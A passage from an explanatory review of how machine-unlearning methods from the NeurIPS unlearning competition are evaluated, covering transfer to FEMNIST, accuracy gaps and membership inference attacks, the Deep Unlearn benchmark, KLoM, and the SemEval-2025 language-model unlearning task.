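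The organizers note that retuning the settings after each swap might have given better results. It is also unclear whether the small gain for Kookmin depends on this forget set, which consists almost entirely of people from the age group that Seif's repair phase favors.

### Images that no method forgets

The organizers also looked at how ε varied from image to image. Finetune left many images with an ε near the upper end of the scale, and the better methods left fewer there. Forget was the only leading entry with very few images above an ε of 4.

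This advantage hardly affects the F-score. Because an image's points halve with each step of 0.5 up the ε scale, lowering its ε from 6 to 3.9 adds less than 0.008 points, while lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 adds 0.5. The ranking therefore depends mostly on how many images a method forgets almost perfectly. Someone who wants to limit the worst failures might well prefer Forget to Sebastian, despite Sebastian's higher F-score.

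A few images were hard for all twelve methods, and others were easy for nearly all of them. For the rest, difficulty often depended on the method. Some images were hard for both Sebastian and Kookmin, but the hardest images for Sebastian were largely different from the hardest for Forget. L1 Sparse, SalUn and Random Label each had a high ε on a group of images that Sebastian handled better. The choice of method therefore matters a good deal for many of the people who ask for deletion, though it makes almost no difference for a few.

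Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, looked for properties that make a forget set hard to unlearn. One, which Triantafillou presents in her talk, is memorization. A model has memorized an example's label if it predicts the label correctly only when that example was in its training data. The original model classified 98.98% of its training images correctly, while a retrained model classifies only 85.6% of the forget set correctly. If the original model was about as accurate on the forget set as on the rest of its training data, it had memorized the labels of roughly one forget-set image in eight.

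Zhao and colleagues also found a possible remedy, which was to divide the forget set into groups by degree of memorization and unlearn the groups one after another. This improved the results, and choosing the best method for each group improved them further. They measured success by accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets, which is much simpler than the F-score. Triantafillou and colleagues left testing such ideas on the competition entries to later work.

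## Tests on other data and with other measures

All the results so far come from one dataset of face images. A company with different data would want to check whether the same methods work on it, but checking takes far more computation than retraining. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore think a method should work on new data with little adjustment. They tested this once, on images of handwriting.

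### From faces to handwriting

FEMNIST contains handwritten digits and letters from many people, which a model has to sort into 62 classes. The organizers drew 30,400 images at random to match the size of CASIA-SURF, and again kept all the images from one person together. The forget set had 467 images, about 2% of the training data. They used the same network, a ResNet-18, but trained it for 120 epochs instead of 30. The original model classified 95.76% of the test images correctly, nearly as many as on the faces. The organizers made the two problems similar to give the old settings the best chance of working, so this is a fairly easy test of transfer.

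"Are we making progress in unlearning?" reports the methods' scores under Reuse-N-N, first with the settings from the face dataset and then after light tuning, which meant trying three values for each of three settings. Sebastian was by far the best with unchanged settings and remained one of the strongest after tuning, perhaps because it is so simple. Some of the other entries beat the older methods, but Random Label, an older method, outperformed some of the entries.

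Fanchuan, which won the contest, transferred badly to FEMNIST. The organizers tried 27 combinations of its three learning rates, and none worked well. Seif could not run as submitted because its class weights assume ten classes and the age distribution of the face dataset, so the organizers replaced its loss with ordinary cross-entropy. They list no FEMNIST settings for Sun or Forget and apparently left both out, which is unfortunate because Forget had one of the two best F-scores on the face dataset.

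The organizers warn that a poor result here does not mean a method can't work on FEMNIST, and that thorough tuning might change the order. Their own search supports this, because for each of the four entries with usable settings, at least one of the best values lay at the edge of the range they tried. For Amnesiacs, all three did. The experiment therefore measures how easily someone can reuse a method. It is also fairer in one respect than the comparison on faces, since nobody had designed an algorithm for this dataset, which makes Random Label's good result more informative.

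### Simpler measures of forgetting

Few researchers can afford to train a thousand models for each test, so most use something simpler. The most common choice is the accuracy gap, the absolute difference between the unlearned and the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set. On the faces, Finetune classified 93.6% of the forget set correctly and retraining 85.6%, a gap of 8 points. (Triantafillou and colleagues call this the "lowest" gap, but they also write that Finetune does poorly on both measures, so they presumably mean the worst.)

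Finetune also had the lowest F-score, but the two measures agree much less about the other methods, several of which had similar gaps and very different F-scores. The measures can disagree because accuracy is an average. Two models can both get 856 of 1,000 faces right while making their mistakes on different faces. Accuracy also ignores how confident a model is. In the Japanese replication, for example, Seif and the transposed weights had almost the same accuracy on the forget set, but Seif had a much higher final score even though its test accuracy was lower.

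The organizers also tried a simple membership inference attack, in which they trained a classifier to tell the forget set from the test set by the unlearned model's loss on each image. If both sets had the same mix of images, the classifier would be 50% accurate on a perfectly unlearned model. The contest's forget set has an unusual mix of ages, so they used the classifier's accuracy on retrained models as the target instead. They repeated the attack on 500 unlearned and 500 retrained models. The entries seemed to do better than Finetune and to rank differently than they did by F-score, but the confidence intervals were too wide to establish either.

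Other researchers have found this type of attack uninformative too. In *SUPREME*, Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) tested six methods, none of them contest entries, on photographs of celebrities. When they removed all the images of one person, the attack gave nearly the same result for every method. Yet the methods' accuracy on new photographs of that person differed from that of a retrained model by between 0 and 89 percentage points. The researchers could not tell whether the methods protected privacy equally well or the attack was too weak.

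### An independent benchmark

The largest independent test of the contest entries is the Deep Unlearn benchmark by Cadet and colleagues, which first appeared in October 2024 and was published in 2025. It compares 18 methods, including all except Forget of the seven entries in the organizers' analysis, and the transposing method from the fifth-placed entry, which is missing from that analysis.

Cadet and colleagues used five image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), UTKFace (faces labeled by age), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained a ResNet-18 on all five and TinyViT, a small vision transformer with a very different design, on all but UTKFace. For each of these nine combinations of data and network, they started from ten original models with different random seeds. They gave every method 300 tuning trials, over ten times as many as the organizers gave the older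 methods.

They did not use the F-score. Their first measure, retention deviation, compares the unlearned model's accuracy with the retrained model's:

deviation = |retain ratio − 1| + |forget ratio − 1| + |test ratio − 1|,

where each ratio is the unlearned model's accuracy on that set divided by the retrained model's. Zero is a perfect match. Unlike the contest's final score, this measure penalizes a model for being more accurate than retraining as well as for being less accurate.

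Their second measure, indiscernibility, comes from the same kind of simple attack that the organizers tried:

indiscernibility = 1 − |2 × attack accuracy − 1|.

An attack that is right 50% of the time gives a perfect 1, and one that is right 54% of the time gives 0.92.

For each combination of data and network, a clustering algorithm sorted the methods into best, average and worst groups. Cadet and colleagues then ranked the methods by how many times, out of a possible nine, they were in the best group. The table gives each method's rank, with that count in brackets.

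| Method | Name in Deep Unlearn | Retention deviation | Indiscernibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kookmin | Masked-Small-Gradients | 1 (8) | 1 (9) |
| Finetune | Fine-tuning | 1 (8) | 3 (6) |
| Sebastian | Prune-Reinitialize-Match-Quantize | 2 (7) | 3 (6) |
| Transposed weights | Convolution-Transpose | 3 (7) | 1 (9) |
| Amnesiacs | Knowledge-Distillation-Entropy | 3 (7) | 2 (7) |
| Seif | Confuse-Finetune-Weaken | 3 (7) | 2 (7) |
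| Fanchuan | Forget-Contrast-Strengthen | 4 (6) | 5 (5) |
| SalUn | Saliency Unlearning | 4 (6) | 3 (6) |
| NegGrad+ | Negative Gradient Plus | 5 (5) | 5 (5) |
| SCRUB | SCRUB | 6 (4) | 6 (5) |
| Sun | Repeated-Noise-Injection | 7 (2) | 2 (7) |

Kookmin came first on both measures. The transposing method did nearly as well and was the fastest of the leading methods, on average more than ten times as fast as retraining with a ResNet-18. Fanchuan's ranks overstate its performance because tied methods share a rank. Six methods did better on accuracy and nine on indiscernibility. On the whole, these results support the organizers' claim of progress, since most of the contest entries rank above SCRUB and NegGrad+ on both measures.

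Finetune had the lowest F-score on the faces, but here it ties for first place on accuracy. The different measure and the tuning are both likely reasons. The contest's baseline trained for one epoch, about 3% of the original training, whereas the tuned version in Deep Unlearn took between an eighth and a quarter of the time it takes to retrain a ResNet-18. The organizers tuned the five methods from the literature but describe only this one-epoch version of Finetune, so a longer run might have done much better on the faces.

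### What the ranking hides

Kookmin's first place conceals a serious failure. These are the results for CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18:

| Method | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Deviation | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 100% | 55% | 55% | 0.00 | 49% |
| No unlearning | 98% | 98% | 56% | 0.85 | 73% |
| Fanchuan | 98% | 54% | 55% | 0.04 | 54% |
| Finetune | 98% | 55% | 54% | 0.05 | 50% |
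| Transposed weights | 99% | 53% | 53% | 0.07 | 49% |
| Sebastian | 97% | 47% | 46% | 0.32 | 50% |
| Kookmin | 91% | 38% | 38% | 0.71 | 50% |

Kookmin lost almost a third of the model's accuracy on new images, and its deviation is close to that of a model with no unlearning. Its indiscernibility is still perfect because the attack compares the forget set with the test set, and the damaged model is equally bad at both. On this dataset, Fanchuan came closer to retraining in accuracy than any other method.

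The clustering hid Kookmin's failure. Plain gradient ascent had a deviation of 1.61, so much worse than the other methods that it formed the worst group alone, and Kookmin's deviation of 0.71 was therefore classed as average. With TinyViT on the same images, Kookmin reached 56% test accuracy, against 60% for retraining, so the dataset alone does not explain the failure.

MNIST distorts the ranking in another way. Retrained models classify 99% of its digits correctly, including those in the forget set, so there is very little to forget. With a ResNet-18, the original model had a deviation of 0.01 and an indiscernibility of 0.98 without any unlearning. MNIST still accounts for two of the nine combinations, and the clustering algorithm divides the methods into three groups on both, as it does on the other seven.

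Cadet and colleagues also counted how often each method was on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other method beat it on both measures. Seif was on it four times, Finetune and the transposing method three times each, and Kookmin never. Tiny differences can decide which methods are on the frontier, so this doesn't make Kookmin a bad method. But it is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that Kookmin "consistently outperforms all metrics". It would be fairer to say that Kookmin was usually close to the best method and once far from it.

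The simple attack has another weakness on retrained models. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, it labeled 10% of the forget-set images as forgotten for all ten seeds, although the retrained models had never seen those images. Its labels evidently depended on the images themselves rather than on traces of training.

To address this, Cadet and colleagues ran a stronger attack, U-LiRA, on the leading methods. It trains many extra models and estimates, separately for each image, how confident a model tends to be after unlearning the image and how confident it tends to be if it never saw it. Triantafillou and colleagues consider this attack the closest to their own evaluation. Kookmin and the transposing method both resisted the attack well, which is better evidence of forgetting than their indiscernibility scores. However, Cadet and colleagues ran U-LiRA only on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18.

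### Random forget sets are a different problem

The data to be forgotten also differed. In the contest, methods had to forget all the images of certain people, almost all from one age group, whereas in Deep Unlearn they had to forget a random 10% of the training images. A person who leaves a photo service usually wants all their photographs deleted, and these resemble one another, so random removal may represent deletion requests less well than Cadet and colleagues think.

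A random forget set also makes the target easier to find. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, show why. If the forget set is a random sample of n examples, a retrained model should be about as accurate on it as on new data, because it has seen neither. The chance that the two accuracies differ by t or more is at most

2 × exp(−2 × n × t²).

Deep Unlearn's forget set for CIFAR-100 has 4,250 images, so the chance that retraining's accuracy on the forget and test sets differs by 3 percentage points or more is below one in a thousand. Retraining gave 55% accuracy on both. An engineer can therefore use the test set to estimate the target accuracy on the forget set without retraining. This doesn't work for the contest's faces, where retraining is about ten percentage points less accurate on the forget set than on the test set. A method that does well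 on random forget sets may still miss the target on these faces.

The size of the forget set also matters. In a second experiment, Andreou and colleagues removed a random 0.1% of the celebrity photographs, about 18 images, and the results varied widely from seed to seed. For random labeling with a ResNet-18, accuracy on the forget set averaged 49 percentage points below that of a retrained model, with a standard deviation of 34. With so few images, much of that spread may come from which ones were drawn.

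### Gradient ascent and a newer measure

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues evaluated unlearning with KLoM, a measure that resembles the organizers' approach and comes from earlier work by Georgiev and colleagues. For each image, it compares the margins of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. The margin is roughly how far a model's score for the correct class is ahead of its scores for the others. KLoM is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of margins, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero if they are identical.

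The main practical difference is that Mavrothalassitis and colleagues combine the results for single images by taking the 95th percentile instead of an average. A method therefore does well only if at least 95% of the images have a low divergence. This gives much more weight than the F-score does to the people for whom unlearning works badly.

They tested gradient ascent on the forget set, with and without descent on the retain set, using a small network and CIFAR-10. Most runs either barely changed the original model or ruined it. In the best case they describe, combining descent and ascent improved forgetting without ruining the model, but removing 0.2% of the data this way took about 25% as long as retraining.

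They explain this by the similarity between the forget set and the retain set. Pushing a model to fail on some pictures of cats also makes it worse on other pictures of cats. When the forget set is random, pushing accuracy on the forgotten images below accuracy on new ones also moves the model away from the retrained model it is meant to match. They also prove that, for a simple linear classifier, combining gradient ascent and descent can leave the model further from the retrained one than doing nothing would.

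This fits the result for NegGrad+, which worked best on the faces when it used almost no gradient ascent. Of the seven entries, only Fanchuan trains the model with ascent. The experiments don't directly apply to it because it uses a different loss and repairs the model after each round.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also object to choosing a method's settings by its score on the final measure. With enough runs on an easy forget set, even plain gradient ascent will appear to work, as it did for them with ten random images. The organizers tuned the older methods this way, which probably made those methods look better than they would in practice.

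Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, examined networks' inner layers, which KLoM and the F-score don't measure. They tested unlearning methods by removing 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The methods came close to retraining in accuracy. But the internal features of every unlearned model were more similar to those of the original model than to those of the retrained one, and the ranking of the methods changed with the type of measure. Removing whole classes is a different task from removing a few people, so the contest entries might do better or worse on such a test.

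### Reusing the contest's score

Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *When unlearning is free*, wanted to apply the contest's score to the three top-ranked entries, but the face dataset was no longer freely available. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 instead.

They try to save time by leaving training examples that hardly affected the model out of the unlearning run. They estimate each example's influence, which is how much the model's predictions would change without it. Leaving the least influential examples out of both the forget set and the retain set cut the running time by up to about half, with little change in accuracy.

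Kleiman and colleagues then computed the contest's score for Fanchuan on CIFAR-10. The F-score was 0.0191 with the full forget set and 0.0213 after they dropped the 60% of examples with the least influence. They conclude that there is no discernible difference, but they used only 20 unlearned and 20 retrained models, where the contest used 512. With 20 models of each kind, the largest finite ε is about 2.9, which scores 0.031 on the contest's scale. An average of 0.019 requires more than a third of the images to have scored practically nothing because an attack separated the two groups of models perfectly. If Kleiman and colleagues kept the original scale, the test had little power to detect worse forgetting.

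### A competition for language models

A later competition had to work without retrained models. In *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) asked participants to remove text from two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The models had memorized short invented stories, biographies of invented people with details such as phone numbers, and real biographies from Wikipedia. As in the NeurIPS contest, teams submitted code, which the organizers ran on private forget and retain sets. In total, 24 teams made more than 100 submissions.

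The final score was the plain average of three numbers:

- The first combined twelve tests of whether the model could still complete the documents or answer questions about them. It rewarded failure on the forget set and success on the retain set.
- The second came from a membership inference attack and was highest when the attack did no better than guessing.
- The third was accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

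For the larger model, the organizers also disqualified any entry whose MMLU accuracy fell below 0.371, which was 75% of the starting value.

The team SHA256 had the highest average, 0.711, but that minimum ruled it out of first place because its MMLU accuracy had dropped to 0.275. AILS-NTUA won with an average of 0.706, and its MMLU accuracy fell only from 0.494 to 0.443. The NeurIPS contest had no such minimum.

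The measures can give very different results for the same model. The second-placed team, ZJUKLAB, scored 0.944 on the document tests but only 0.048 on the attack, which means the attack could separate forgotten biographies from unseen ones almost perfectly. Ramakrishna and colleagues suggest that some information remained in the model. The opposite is also possible, because the attack can identify forgotten texts just as well when the model assigns them unnaturally low probabilities, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

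A retrained model would help settle such questions, but Ramakrishna and colleagues considered retraining infeasible because it would mean repeating a language model's entire training. That is true for the Wikipedia biographies, which were in the original training data, but the models learned the invented stories and people only in a short finetuning stage at the end. For those two tasks, the organizers could have repeated that stage without the forget set and used the result as a reference.
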